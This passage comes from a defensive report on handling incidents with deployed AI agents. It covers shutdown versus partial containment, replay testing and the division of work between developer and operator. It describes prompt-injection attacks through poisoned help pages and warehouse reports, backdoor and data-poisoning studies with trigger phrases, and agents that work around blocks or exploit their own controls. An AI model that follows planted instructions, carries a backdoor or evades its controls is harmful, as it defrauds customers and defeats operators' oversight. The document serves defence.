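Services should also check permission at every request. The agencies describe a hypothetical agent that sorts customer support tickets and checks its permissions only when it starts. An attacker compromises a scheduling component that the agent uses, and the agent keeps using its old permissions to reach sensitive account functions. The network has weak segmentation, meaning few barriers between its parts, so the attacker moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A central service that approves or denies each request would give responders one place to block the agent's requests. Better segmentation would let them isolate the ticket agent without taking billing offline.

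The NCSC says agents should always run in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that controls what they can reach. It sets out four levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access to a locally run model with no external connection. At the intermediate levels, an operator can block connections by default and allow only those on a list. This makes it easier to isolate an agent in an emergency, because staff can shorten the existing list instead of working out what the agent connects to.

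#### Limits that act by themselves

Fail-safe defaults are settings that put a system in a safe state when something goes wrong. The agencies advise that an agent in an uncertain situation should stop and refer the matter to a person. They also recommend graceful degradation, in which the system keeps some functions when others fail. For example, the retailer's agent might lose the power to pay refunds but continue to track parcels. Stopping when uncertain may not work if the agent itself judges whether it is uncertain, because an agent that has read a forged returns policy may be sure that every refund is due.

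The automatic permission cuts that the agencies recommend don't depend on the agent being uncertain. TechTarget describes a similar device, a circuit breaker that halts an agent when it exceeds a spending or rate limit. Suppose the retailer normally pays three refunds a minute, or 15 in five minutes. A breaker that holds further refunds after 30 in any five minutes would act in under a minute, and at most 30 wrong refunds would get through. It would also trip if the retailer recalled a faulty kettle and legitimate refunds surged, so it should hold payments for review rather than cancel them.

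Human approval of high-impact actions works poorly at this speed. The agencies say that the operator, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, but a £30 refund isn't high-impact by itself. The agent could pay all 600 refunds without crossing a threshold of, say, £500 per refund, so the retailer also needs a limit on the running total. Staff also can't check every refund once trouble starts. If each check takes 30 seconds, one person can handle two a minute, and the retailer would need 20 people to keep up with the agent.

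### Working through the refund example

The table below assumes that an employee notices the problem as it starts and that each technical step takes the time shown. The retailer would have to measure its own times in a drill.

| What the retailer does | When it takes effect | Wrong refunds paid by then | What customers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses first, then acts | 15 minutes | 600 | Nothing until then |
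| Disables a help page it suspects | 5 minutes, if the guess is right | 200; still rising if the guess is wrong | Answers that depend on that page |
| Revokes the agent's refund credential, with hour-long tokens | Up to 62 minutes | Up to 2,480 | Automatic refunds |
| Revokes the same credential, with five-minute tokens | Up to 7 minutes | Up to 280 | Automatic refunds |
| Requires a person to approve each refund | 2 minutes | 80 | Fast refunds |
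| Holds the refund queue | 1 minute | 40 | Automatic refunds |
| Shuts the agent down | 1 minute | 40 | Everything the agent does |
| Relies on the automatic breaker | Under 1 minute | At most 30 | Automatic refunds |

Holding the refund queue saves as much money as shutting the agent down and inconveniences customers much less. It also keeps the agent running so that staff can examine it. The retailer should tell the agent's customers what is happening, because the agent may keep promising refunds that aren't coming. Somebody should also phone the payment company, since neither holding the queue nor shutting the agent down recalls refunds that have left the queue but that the bank hasn't yet completed.

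Staff should then watch the agent closely for a few minutes. If it only repeats its refund requests, they can leave it answering delivery questions while they look for the cause. If it starts sending gift cards, changing bank details or using an account it has never used before, they should shut it down. Any of these would mean the problem is wider than refunds. An attacker may be directing the agent, or the agent may be working around the block, and staff can no longer list everything they would need to disable.

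If no such hold exists, the retailer should shut the agent down in the first minute, before staff understand the problem. Suppose a shutdown inconveniences 20 customers a minute, and each costs the retailer £5 in staff time and lost sales. Stopping then costs £100 a minute, while a genuine fault costs £1,200. On those figures, a shutdown is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real is more than one in twelve, so staff can act even when they think a fault is unlikely.

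For other failures, a full shutdown can do more harm than the fault. If the agent were giving the wrong closing time for one shop, for example, each error would cost perhaps a few pence on average, and blocking that answer would be enough. Partial containment also makes sense when staff have traced the harm to one component and can see the harm stop. Full shutdown is better when the harm is fast, hard to reverse or spreading, particularly if the agent has broad permissions.

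### Full stop or smallest possible unit?

The NCSC calls for an immediate off switch. This appears to conflict with AI-IRS, in which the AI Safety Institute wants operators to contain "the smallest possible unit", such as one outside service or one data source.

The institute bases its case on the disruption that stopping a system can cause. It points out that an AI system that takes over several business decisions can become a single point of failure, so switching it off may halt work unrelated to the fault. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, likewise warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations and that organisations need a plan for one. If the retailer has dismissed the people who used to process refunds by hand, switching off its system will be more disruptive.

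Responders have to identify the smallest unit before they can stop it. The institute accepts that they may choose one that is too small or too large, because close links between models, data and outside services make the right unit hard to determine. In the refund case, stopping too much annoys customers for a quarter of an hour, but stopping too little is worse because 40 payments a minute can keep going out while staff believe they have fixed the problem.

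The NCSC says operators must be able to shut everything down, but it doesn't tell them to do so at every alarm. It also recommends narrow permissions and layers of isolation, which make smaller stops possible too. An operator can have both options, but which to use first is still disputed.

A workable rule is for staff to use the narrowest measure they already know will stop the harm, whatever its cause. This is usually at the point where the harm leaves the system, such as the payment queue, rather than where they think it entered. They should set a short deadline, perhaps two minutes, and stop the whole system if the harm continues. Once the system is safe, they can restore one function at a time as they rule out causes. Responders would then use the institute's method mostly during recovery, when they know enough for it to work.

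The full stop should come first when an agent may be resisting control. The NCSC warns that agents can find and exploit weaknesses in the technical controls around them, and a fine-grained stop has more parts that could be weak. The retailer should test both kinds of stop before it needs them, while the agent and its sub-agents are running, and time how long the last payment takes to stop.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

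All of this assumes that stopping a system makes it safe, which is true of a refund agent but often false in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes in places such as factories, power stations and water works. The AI Safety Institute notes that an agent connected to robots or control systems can cause abnormal behaviour in the physical world. Disconnecting the agent can also cause such behaviour.

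Suppose an AI system controls the pump that fills a water tank. Staff see strange commands and shut the AI down, but the pump keeps running at its last setting. The tank has room for another 6,000 litres and the pump delivers 500 litres a minute, so the tank will overflow in 12 minutes. If the nearest engineer is 20 minutes away, 4,000 litres will spill before anyone can close the valve. Cutting power to the pump would prevent the spill, but if the tank supplies a hospital or cools a machine, letting it run dry could do more harm than the overflow.

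*Careful adoption* refers readers to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, for advice on governing AI in this setting. To stop an AI system safely, such a plant needs a trained person or a conventional controller with fixed rules to take over. At the water works, a simple float switch would be enough to turn off the pump when the tank is full.

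Staff therefore move control to the fallback first, confirm from the instruments that it is working, and only then isolate the AI. If the AI is about to cause immediate physical harm, they can't wait for that check, so an independent safety device has to be able to override the AI. The AI must not be able to change that device or its limits.

The fallback also has to be independent of whatever went wrong. If a faulty sensor reports that the tank is half empty, a conventional controller that reads the same sensor will overfill it just as the AI did. People have to stay in practice, because an engineer who hasn't run the pumps by hand for three years may not manage it in 12 minutes. Operators should include the handover in drills and find out how long the plant can run on the fallback, since an investigation may take days.

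These demands are a strong argument for keeping AI agents away from such controls. *Careful adoption* says agents should do only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude most control of a power station or water supply. Yet the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners open the document by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. An operator that has gone beyond the advice needs to know, before it starts using an agent, what will run the plant when the agent is shut down.

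## How is the cause found and the system restored?

Once the harm has stopped, staff have to find out what caused it. Suppose a business customer asks the retailer's assistant which bank account to pay an invoice into, and the assistant gives a stranger's account number. The assistant writes its answer from help pages and from the retailer's current payment details, which an outside service supplies. Staff have blocked payment questions and warned the customer. The false number could have come from a poisoned help page or a fault in the outside service, or the model may have made it up.

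### What to preserve

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) matches possible causes of an incident to the records that would confirm or rule them out. The table applies this list to the retailer and adds file hashes.

| Evidence | Why it matters here |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | The customer may have pasted in the number herself, perhaps from a forged invoice |
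| System prompt, with its edit history | Someone may have changed the instructions on payment questions |
| Retrieved documents, as the model received them | The live page may have changed since, and a human reader may not see hidden text |
| Model version and configuration | A replay on a newer version tests a different system |
| Sampling settings | These control how much chance enters each answer, and so how often the fault appears |
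| Tool calls and replies, including errors | The service may have returned the false number, the right one or nothing |
| Memory | An instruction that the assistant stored last month may still affect its answers |
| Change logs | They show what differed between the last sound answer and the first false one |
| File hashes | They show which files have changed since somebody approved them |

An edit history can quickly reveal the cause of an incident. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company attributed this to a change to the system prompt. Without that history, engineers might have spent days examining the model.

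A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different one. If the hash of a help page no longer matches that of the approved copy, somebody has altered the page. A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed, so it can't reveal a problem that was already in the approved copy.

Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer. That text might show that the service returned nothing and the model made up the missing information. But Ezell and colleagues warn that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so staff should treat it only as a lead.

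Some of this evidence is kept only for a limited time. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and, under agreements with some approved customers, kept nothing. An operator that discovers a fault six weeks after it occurred may have to rely on its own copies.

### Replaying the request

Staff can start by searching the saved documents and the service's reply for the false number. If they find it, the text containing it is a likely source. If they don't, an attacker may still have spelled the number out in words or hidden it in an image. Staff can also ask the question several times, because an invented number will often vary between answers while a planted one will usually stay the same.

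Staff then replay the request in a test copy of the system that cannot reach customers or move money. They first run it exactly as recorded, say 100 times, and might get the false number 20 times. Then they change one component at a time, restoring each one before changing the next.

| What staff change | If a help page is poisoned | If the service is faulty | If the model made the number up |
|---|---|---|---|
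| Nothing | Fault appears | Fault appears | Fault appears |
| Clean copies of the help pages | Fault stops | Fault continues | Fault continues |
| A correct reply from the service | Fault continues | Fault stops | Fault continues |
| A different model | Fault probably continues | Fault probably continues | Fault probably stops or changes |

As with the bad link, a single clean answer proves little, so staff have to repeat each replay. If the fault still appears in 20% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing only clean answers is:

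- 0.8 = 80% after one run
- 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% after five runs
- 0.8¹³ ≈ 5.5% after 13 runs
- 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 4.4% after 14 runs

Staff therefore need 14 clean runs before the chance of missing the fault falls below 5%. Dividing three by the fault rate gives a quick estimate, which is 15 here.

Staff should run most replays at the original settings, including the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. If they set it to zero to make the runs match, the model will always pick the most likely next piece of text. If the false number was only ever the second most likely, it will never appear, and staff will clear a system that is still faulty.

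Changing one component at a time can also mislead when causes combine. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that several changes had looked beneficial individually but may have caused the problem together. When two changes cause a fault together, undoing either one could stop it, so each would look like the only cause.

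If an attacker has planted the number on two pages, removing either one leaves the fault in place, so neither appears to be the cause. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes RAGForensics, a tool that deals with this by identifying the retrieved texts responsible for a wrong answer, then retrieving again until no poisoned text remains among the top results. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) traces an answer to the characters within a passage that best explain it. Both tools start from an answer that somebody already suspects. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) presents a method that doesn't need a suspect answer, so it could also find planted answers that no customer has reported.

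### Looking beyond the broken part

Suppose the replays trace the number to a help page where someone planted it. Investigators using CAST, the method of causal analysis that the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend, would ask why the retailer's controls let the page do harm, whereas a search for one broken part would end with the retailer deleting the page. They would map the people, rules and software that should have prevented the loss, then ask why each decision seemed reasonable at the time.

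Investigators might find that suppliers could edit the page because the retailer set its permissions when only people read it. They might also find that the web team set the index to update hourly without review because customers had complained about outdated answers. The finance team would have objected to the assistant answering payment questions, but nobody told them it did. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* describes how safe designs often become unsafe when later changes break the assumptions behind them. Deleting the page fixes none of these problems, and an attacker could plant another the same day.

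CAST is even more useful when no component has failed. Leveson's *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a related method for finding hazards in advance, is based on the premise that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components that are working as designed. For example, the outside service might return a blank when it is busy, as documented, and the system prompt might require complete answers, which is usually sensible. Together, these lead the model to fill the blank with an invented number. Replacing the blank with the correct number in a replay would stop the fault, so staff might wrongly blame the service.

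The evidence for CAST comes mostly from other fields. In *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System*, a newly trained hospital safety team used it on an incident and learned more than with the conventional method, including why managers had made unsafe decisions. That is encouraging, but it is only one incident in one hospital, and the agencies give no worked example for an AI system. CAST also takes time, so the retailer should save it for serious or repeated incidents and needn't finish it before every repair.

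### Repairs for different causes

| Cause | Repair | What staff may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned document | Disable the page, rebuild the index from a clean copy and restrict editing | Copies in caches, in the assistant's memory and on other pages |
| Faulty outside service | Fix or replace the service, and reject blank or unverified replies | Wrong details that the system has already stored |
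| Hallucination | Change the prompt, or let ordinary software supply the fact | New errors that the changed prompt causes elsewhere |
| Bad edit to the system prompt | Restore the approved version | Who else can edit it |
| Bad model update | Roll back to the previous version | Prompts and tools that staff have since adapted to the new version |
| Poisoned training data | Return to a model trained before the poison arrived, or retrain without it | When the poison arrived |

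A prompt that forbids the assistant to invent account numbers will probably make the fault rarer, but can't guarantee that it won't happen again. A better repair is to stop using the model to generate account numbers. When a customer asks where to pay, the assistant could select a "show payment details" function, and ordinary software would display the number from the finance system.

Retraining is the slowest and usually the most expensive repair. The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests removing malicious training data "and/or" additional retraining, but removing the data alone does not change a model that has already learned from it. The institute also says organisations need a common recovery protocol, which nobody has yet written.

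### When the last good version was already poisoned

A rollback works only if the earlier version was sound. A version is often called "known good" only because nobody had noticed a problem with it. It may still contain a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and that can stay hidden for months.

Suppose the retailer retrains its own model every month. An attacker slips poisoned examples into the data in March and first uses the trigger phrase in September. The versions from April to August passed every test because no tester knew the phrase. Rolling back to August would restore the service but leave the backdoor in place.

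Poisoning a model may take surprisingly little material. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this on 72 models trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Their training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish.

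With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

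Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach a model, and the study did not test whether such a backdoor survives the safety training that developers give a model before release. The result still undermines the assumption that a large enough dataset will make a small amount of poisoned data harmless.

Adding clean data may not repair a model. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a similar backdoor in the same study, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where clean data had the opposite effect. The researchers instructed a model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 sequences of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on them alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists that the model had written for other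 users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never when it didn't.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the number task with the name, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It tends to attribute German to the task, which never comes up in ordinary chat. The clean lists show the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for the share of the hidden behaviour that the model shows:

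L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the two kinds match, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the name, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples gives L ≈ 76%. The researchers treat the formula as a simplified hypothesis, and they used small models and poisoned data they made themselves.

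This finding means that a team can't show that a suspicious batch of data is safe by training a model on that batch alone. The team has to test the model it intends to release, trained on the full mixture of data. It is safer to leave out the whole batch and start from a version of the model that predates it.

To help date the poisoning, staff can replay the request that exposed the fault on each older version of the model, with enough runs on each. If the June version shows the fault, the poison arrived by June, and staff should look further back. A clean result for May is weaker evidence that the poison arrived later, so staff should also check when the suspicious data entered the training set. An operator that rents its model will need the vendor to run these checks.

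### Can anyone fix prompt injection?

If the cause was a hidden instruction, staff can delete it, but the model could still follow the next one. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the NCSC in December 2025, argues that this weakness may never go away completely.

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a web form, for example in the surname box, and a badly written website passes it to the database to run. Developers can fix this with parameterised queries, which send the website's command and the surname separately, so that the database never treats the surname as a command.

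David C points out that a language model has no such separation. It receives the operator's instructions and the help page as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can label the help page as data or train the model to give it less authority, but the underlying technology does not enforce the distinction between instructions and data. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises operators to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. If an operator cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable.

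*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) agrees that the problem lies in how current models represent text, but suggests that different designs might avoid it. It compares prompt injection to buffer overflows, an older flaw in which a program's data overwrites its instructions. Defences against buffer overflows took about three decades to mature. The comparison is only an analogy, but whatever the timescale, operators dealing with an incident now can't wait for a new kind of model.

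Designers of architectural defences reply that a system can be secure even if its model isn't. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger any consequential action. In one of their six patterns, the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to her boss, a hidden instruction in the calendar can't add a second email to a stranger. In another pattern, a model with no tools reads the untrusted text, and a separate model that never sees the text decides what to do.

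*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a guarantee of this kind for agents that follow a plan fixed in advance. If, before the model first reads untrusted text, the system permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call, then injection leaks nothing that the plan wouldn't have revealed anyway. The guarantee assumes that each injected instruction makes a single call and that secrets don't affect when the model obeys. It doesn't cover agents whose model chooses every step, including many of those that operators find most useful. The restriction also blocks legitimate work, since an agent that has lost its email tool can't reply to a message it reads.

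The two sides are fairly close and differ mainly over whether a secure system around a vulnerable model counts as a fix. David C recommends safeguards outside the model and cites the paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who themselves doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees.

Neither a fixed plan nor the withdrawal of a tool would be enough to prevent the false account number, because the harm is in the answer itself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that planted text could still rewrite the body of the email to the boss. The retailer needs the stricter design in which the model only selects a function and never writes the payment details.

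### What "eradication" can mean

In an ordinary incident, eradication means removing the attacker's software and fixing the weakness that let it in. After a prompt injection, staff can remove every copy of the planted text they find and restrict who can edit the source, but they can't remove the model's tendency to follow such text. *MATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, concludes that the impact of an injection depends on what the agent can do. Eradication should therefore include removing the capabilities that made the attack harmful. This also protects against some failures that involve no attacker, such as a model issuing a malformed database command that overwrites customers' bookings.

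Staff can check whether the retailer has done this by putting the planted text back into a test copy of the repaired system. If the false number returns, they have cleaned up after one attack but remain exposed to the next. If no customer could receive the number even with the text in place, the repair doesn't depend on finding every poisoned page. Somebody with the authority to accept the remaining risk should then do so in writing.

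### A test before returning to service

The Australian centre and its partners don't say how to decide when a rolled-back agent is ready to return to service. They admit that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agents "nearly impossible". The operator therefore has to set its own test, which should depend on how much harm the operator can tolerate.

The 14 runs that helped to find the cause are too few for this purpose. Suppose the repair only reduced the fault from 20% of answers to 1%. The system would still pass a 14-run test 87% of the time. If the retailer answers 200 payment questions a day, it would then send about two customers a day to the wrong account. A reasonable test for the exact version that will go live might require that:

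- the recorded request produces no false number in 300 runs, which makes a fault rate of 1% or more unlikely;
- the planted text, in new wordings and on other pages, never puts an unapproved account number in front of a customer;
- the assistant still answers ordinary questions correctly;
- the alerts and the off switch work on the repaired system.

The third condition matters because an assistant that refuses every question would pass the first two. Dongol similarly warns that a monitor that blocks every action is perfectly secure and useless. The second condition is the hardest to meet by testing alone, because real attackers adapt. Dongol cites research in which adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences.

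The agencies recommend phased deployment for new agents, with access and autonomy increasing in steps, and the retailer can restore its agent the same way after the test. It could start with delivery questions. For the first five days of payment questions, an employee could check every account number before the customer sees it. If all 1,000 are correct, the true fault rate is probably below 0.3%, and the retailer can decide whether that is low enough to stop checking. The retailer should take payment questions offline again if the employee finds a single false number.

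## What falls to the developer, and what to the operator?

A retailer that rents its model can't look inside it, rerun a version the vendor has withdrawn or find out whether other customers have the same fault. The vendor can't tell whether a refund was due or which bank account a help page should list. Both therefore have to work on an incident, and the agencies' main documents divide that work differently.

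### How the documents divide the work

In the 2023 *Guidelines*, the NCSC and its partners address almost everything to "providers". A provider should plan for different kinds of incident, train its responders to assess those that involve AI, and keep critical digital resources in offline backups that a network intruder can't reach. It should also give customers high-quality audit logs at no extra charge, so that they can respond to incidents themselves. Otherwise, an operator may find during an incident that the logs it needs come only with a more expensive subscription.

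The agencies define a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. The retailer's assistant carries the retailer's name, so the retailer is probably a provider to its customers, while the vendor is a provider to the retailer. Each could read the advice on backups and assume it was meant for the other. The agencies accept that a simple split between provider and user is increasingly uncommon, because providers build on other firms' models, data and services.

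Besides developers and system operators, the UK government's Code of Practice names data custodians, who control the permissions and integrity of the data a system uses. One organisation can hold several of these roles. Under clause 6.5, both developers and operators "shall create, test and maintain" one plan for managing AI incidents and another for recovering from them. Only operators must adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI systems.

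Under clause 10.3, developers and operators "should support End-users and Affected Entities" to limit the damage during and after a cyber security incident, and should agree the process in contracts with end-users. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system, while affected entities feel its effects less directly and may never have used it. The clause is only a recommendation. It applies to cyber security incidents, so it may not help a customer whom a hallucination misled. It also doesn't specify what the developer owes the operator, since the contracts it mentions are with end-users. A firm that resells AI without developing or deploying it probably falls outside the Code.

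In *Careful adoption*, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say who each part of their advice is mainly for. The part on design is for developers, the part on development is for developers and vendors, and the parts on deployment and operation are for vendors and operators. Logging by default and the means to roll an agent back come under development. Procedures for responding to a compromised agent come under deployment, and the agencies don't separate the vendor's share from the operator's. They suggest that developers consult the deployment part only to check that their products can support its measures, although a developer may be the only party able to examine the model.

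The table compares who should act, according to these documents, with who has the access needed to do so. It applies to operators that reach their model through an outside service.

| Step | Who should act, according to the documents | Who has the access | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Developers and operators under the UK Code; vendors and operators in the 2026 advice | The operator knows the business process; the developer knows how the model tends to fail | Each can write a plan that relies on help the other never promised |
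| Detect | Operators log actions; both should monitor performance and, where useful, internal states | The operator sees what the system does to its customers; the model's host sees internal states and patterns across clients | The operator can't monitor the inside of a rented model, and the host can't recognise a wrong refund |
| Stop | Developers build in ways to interrupt an agent; vendors and operators configure them | The operator controls its own tools and credentials; the host controls the model service | If the vendor runs the whole agent, the operator may have no switch of its own |
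| Investigate | Developers keep an audit trail of models, datasets and prompts; operators log system and user actions | Each holds its own records | The operator has to explain the incident but may have no right to the developer's records |
| Restore | Both keep a recovery plan; operators should be able to restore a known good state | The operator has its prompts and documents; the developer has the older models | The operator can't restore a version that the developer has withdrawn |
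| Notify | Developers tell operators about threats they can't resolve; operators tell end-users | The operator knows its customers; the developer knows who else uses the model | The operator may never hear that another client had the same incident |

The mismatch in the "Investigate" row is probably the most damaging. The UK government requires developers to keep an audit trail, partly to support incident response, but does not require them to show all of it to operators. Developers "should" share documentation of the system's design and "should" log changes to system prompts and other settings, but they only "may" let operators see that log. In the Code, "may" means only that something is possible. A developer could therefore meet every requirement and still refuse to tell the retailer that it had changed the model's settings the night before.

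*Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, written by Sotiropoulos for the UK government, goes further and advises developers to give operators access to the log. The guide offers examples of how to follow the Code but adds no requirements.

### Three ways to obtain a model

#### A model reached through an outside service

An operator using a hosted model can back up nearly everything except the model. Sotiropoulos lists the system prompt, the prompt templates, the documents the chatbot consults, the index and the connection details. If the model service fails or becomes unreliable, the operator switches to a second provider or to a smaller model on its own machines. If it has neither, the chatbot falls back on pre-written messages. Staff have to connect and test the second provider in advance, since a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another.

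The developer can be hard to identify in this arrangement. If the retailer writes the system prompt and connects its own help pages, it has created an AI system and is probably a developer under the Code, while the model company is the developer of the model. Each should then log changes to its own part. If a retail employee rewrites the prompt and the assistant misbehaves the next day, the model company will find nothing unusual in its records.

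The model company may also change the model without the retailer changing anything. Sotiropoulos recommends at least a month's notice of model updates, with a month to try out the new version. The retailer can give its own users that much notice only if the model company tells it in time.

#### A downloaded open-weight model

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, which gives the operator much of the access it lacks with a hosted model. The operator can keep every version it has used, replay an incident on any of them and monitor the model's internal states.

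An operator that runs a downloaded model has no supplier to call during an incident. The developer may not know who has downloaded the model, so it can't warn them individually. In Sotiropoulos's example, a small developer announces changes in a public log and on a mailing list, so the operator needs someone to read both. The developer also publishes a hash of each version, so the operator can check that nobody altered its copy after release.

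Documentation can be poor too. Sotiropoulos describes a company that finds a fraud detection model on a public site. The model raises fewer false alarms than its rivals, but it has no documentation and its developer can't supply any. The Code allows the company to use the model if it justifies the choice in writing, assesses the risks, adds safeguards and shares the documentation with end-users. In the example, the company also signs an agreement with former members of the development team, who help to test the model. This is a clever remedy, but few operators could count on finding and hiring the original team.

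An operator that trains the model further becomes a developer under the Code and has to document the data it adds. In an incident, its own staff will have to answer the questions that other operators would ask a vendor.

#### A system built in-house

An organisation that builds and runs its own system is both developer and operator, so no contract limits its responders' access to the evidence. But the evidence may be spread across teams. Data scientists may have the training records, another team may have the server logs, and only the finance department may know that an account number is wrong.

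The people who built the model can explain it best, but they have a reason to conclude that it works properly. Someone from outside that team should lead the investigation and consult the builders as experts. Most in-house systems also contain outside parts, such as a public dataset or a rented server. The Code recommends that contracts with cloud companies support the operator's incident and recovery plans.

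### The warehouse scenario

The Japan AI Safety Institute illustrates the problem with a hypothetical case in which a hidden instruction in an outside report made a warehouse's AI agent ship goods. Company A developed the model, Company B provided the system, and Company C used it. When C asked what had happened, A said the model was normal and B said the command was unexpected. C lacked the records to investigate further. Its managers scaled back their AI projects and returned to systems that people operate.

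Both replies could be true. Many models follow instructions planted in a document, so this may well be "normal", and B presumably didn't expect a report to contain a shipping order. Neither reply explains why the warehouse started up. The table lists the records that could have shown the cause.

| Record | Who probably holds it | What it would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| The report exactly as the agent received it | C, or B if B runs the agent | The hidden instruction |
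| The agent's log of actions | C, or B if B runs the agent | That the agent ordered the shipment after reading the report |
| Permissions and approvals | C | That the agent could ship goods without a person's consent |
| Model version and recent changes | A | Whether A had changed the model shortly before |
| SBOM for AI | B, with entries from A | Which models, data sources and tools the system contained, and who supplied them |

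The first two records are enough to find the immediate cause. C would have needed no help from A in the institute's better version of the story, because an incident-response AI finds the abnormal command by analysing C's own agent logs, and the system blocks the shipment while other work continues.

If B runs the agent, C needs a contract term that entitles it to the log. The term might require B to hand over the complete record of any disputed order within four hours, including every document the agent read. B could still say that the command was unexpected, but it would have to show C the command.

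The institute tells two similar stories in which different evidence is missing. In the one about wrongly labelled training data, the company that had adapted the model had kept too few training logs to show where the errors came from. A right of access would not have helped, because the necessary logs did not exist. In the one about free returns, the attacker had altered the call centre's FAQ, so the operator needed a history of changes to its own documents. An operator can often secure two of these three kinds of evidence, records of the agent's actions and the history of its documents, without the developer's cooperation.

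Finding the cause doesn't settle who should bear the loss. A's model followed the planted text, B supplied an agent that could be hijacked this way, and C let the agent, which read outside documents, ship goods without approval. The institute looks to the UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, a United Nations template for national laws. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the template attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, which here would be C. But the other party to the deal can't rely on the action if C could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that C didn't expect it.

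The institute worries that this will put too much responsibility on users. Everybody knows that AI can be unpredictable, so people may argue that C should have expected almost anything. With good records, C could at least show which decision led to the shipment and who could have stopped it.

### What an SBOM for AI can settle

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a piece of software, and an SBOM for AI also covers models and datasets. In May, the G7 (2026) published the minimum elements for an AI SBOM, building on a shared vision from June 2025. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, the vision includes entries on models, training, datasets, security properties, licences and infrastructure. It also includes hashes and digital signatures, which let the recipient check that nobody has tampered with the list or the components.

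The list is most useful when somebody reports a problem in a shared component. Suppose the retailer uses five AI products, and researchers find poisoned examples in a public dataset. If each product's list names the datasets used, staff can search for that dataset and learn within minutes which products to investigate. An entry such as "public web data" would be too vague to help. Without usable lists, staff have to phone all five vendors, and each vendor may have to ask the company that trained its model.

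In the warehouse case, when A declared the model normal, C could have used the list to check whether A had examined the version inside its agent or a newer one. But the list couldn't have contained the hidden instruction, because it records a system's components, not what the system reads. The institute acknowledges that an SBOM for AI doesn't directly cover a system's behaviour or detect risks while the system runs.

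Component lists also go out of date. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that tools and agents can load new software packages as they run, so a list from the day of purchase may omit the component that caused the incident. The G7 envisions software that generates the lists automatically and records the changing parts of a system as well as the fixed ones.

The minimum elements are voluntary. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's briefing, suggests that following them could also help with some obligations under the EU's AI Act. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that the G7 document will probably change as AI develops.

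An operator buying a system should ask for an ordinary SBOM too. *Careful adoption* refers buyers to CISA's 2025 minimum elements for these, but the agencies updated those on 29 July in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). Buyers need both kinds of list because, as Sotiropoulos points out, ordinary SBOMs cover software libraries and system components but not models or datasets.

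### Preparing together

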